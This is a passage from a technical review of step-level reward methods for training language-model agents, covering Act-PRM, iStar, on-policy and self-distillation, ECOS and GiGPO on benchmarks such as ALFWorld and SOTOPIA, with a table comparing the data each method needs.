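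An experiment by Choudhury shows that a learner can outperform the reference policy that guides it. The reference policy solved 65% of ALFWorld games, and Choudhury gave its advantages half the weight in the PRM's targets. The learner improved steadily to 82%. Without these advantages, a learner that began at 64% dropped to 32% before recovering. Part of the stability may come from having more data, because the guidance came from 70,000 rollouts of the reference policy, while the PRM otherwise had 10,000.

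When nobody can check the result, ranked traces are probably the best option. If faster attempts rank higher, T-REX can learn to reward speed and may give a higher reward to a method faster than any in the data. But that reward is extrapolated beyond the training data, which is where over-optimisation begins.

### Recorded actions without the reasoning

Software can log a person's clicks and commands with no extra effort from that person, but not the reasoning behind them. *On Learning to Think with Action Process Reward Models* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) introduced Act-PRM, a method for training on such logs.

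The model writes a thought before each recorded action and gets a higher reward the more probable the thought makes that action. In the mug task, the model might assign a 90% probability to the expert's next command, going to the microwave, after the thought "the mug has to be hot first", but only 10% after "the goal is the cabinet". Reinforcement learning then makes thoughts like the first more likely. The paper derives this method from expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit models with hidden variables, which here are the missing thoughts.

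On text games and tool-calling tasks, Act-PRM matched or exceeded SFT on demonstrations with full reasoning, and it did much better than cloning the actions alone. It gets a dense reward from demonstrations without a discriminator or negative examples. However, it rewards agreement with the recorded action, so a thought that leads to another good repair or to the export button gets a low score.

### Rival step signals

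Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, replace demonstrations with outcomes. Their method, iStar, ranks the agent's own rollouts by result and uses DPO to train a second model, $\pi_\phi$, to prefer the better ones. The reward for a turn is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the agent's previous version. If DPO raises the probability of going to the microwave from 60% to 75%, that turn earns $0.22\beta$. Going to the cabinet falls from 40% to 25% and earns $-0.47\beta$. Like an advantage, the score compares actions in the same state.

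iStar adds these step scores to the usual outcome signal. A model can also supply the outcome scores. On SOTOPIA, a benchmark of social conversations, this raised goal completion by up to 14% when the agent talked to itself and by up to 48% when it talked to GPT-4o.

On-policy distillation uses a teacher model that scores the learner's text during training. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) gives the reward for each token as

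$$\log \pi_E(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

with $\pi_E$ for the teacher and $\pi$ for the learner. This is also the logit of StepAgent's ideal discriminator when an action is a single token. Someone with access to the teacher's probabilities can therefore calculate what StepAgent has to estimate from examples.

Even so, distillation has trouble on long tasks. *On Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) found that the learner's text became steadily less probable under the teacher as a rollout went on, and that longer training did not help. The paper addresses this by letting the teacher take some turns early in training. A discriminator that has only the teacher's recordings would probably have trouble in the same late turns.

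Self-distillation does not need a larger model as the teacher. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the teacher is the learner itself with the reference solution in its prompt, and it scores text that the learner wrote without seeing the solution. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the extra information in the teacher's prompt can also be a demonstration. This turns a demonstration into token-level feedback with little compute, but the teacher may score a token highly because it resembles the demonstration rather than because it helps with the task.

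Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ECOS*, correct a similar error in agents whose extra information is advice written from their own attempts. They compare the results of different commands in similar situations to decide how far to trust the teacher. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, their 3- and 7-billion-parameter agents beat GRPO by 11.0 and 7.6 points.

The methods differ most in the data they need:

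| Method | Recorded behaviour | Outcome information | New behaviour from the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| InversePRM | Expert demonstrations | Only to choose a checkpoint | Whole rollouts |
| Success visitation matching | Optional | Success or failure | Whole rollouts |
| Act-PRM | Expert actions | None beyond successful recordings | Thoughts before recorded actions |
| Contrastive IRL | Traces of mixed quality | A ranking | None to fit the reward |
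| iStar | None | A verifier's or model's score | Whole rollouts |
| On-policy distillation | None, but a teacher model must be available | None | Whole rollouts |
| Self-distillation from demonstrations | Demonstrations in the teacher's prompt | None in the basic method | Responses or rollouts |

Simpler methods also do well when outcome rewards are available. GiGPO uses outcome rewards and no demonstrations, and compares actions that different rollouts took from the same state. In the RSPO experiments, GiGPO solved 88.8% of ALFWorld tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 92.4% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Both figures are higher than InversePRM's 86.6%. The base models and training set-ups differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods, but they give no reason to prefer a reward learned by telling expert from learner behaviour when a program can check the result.
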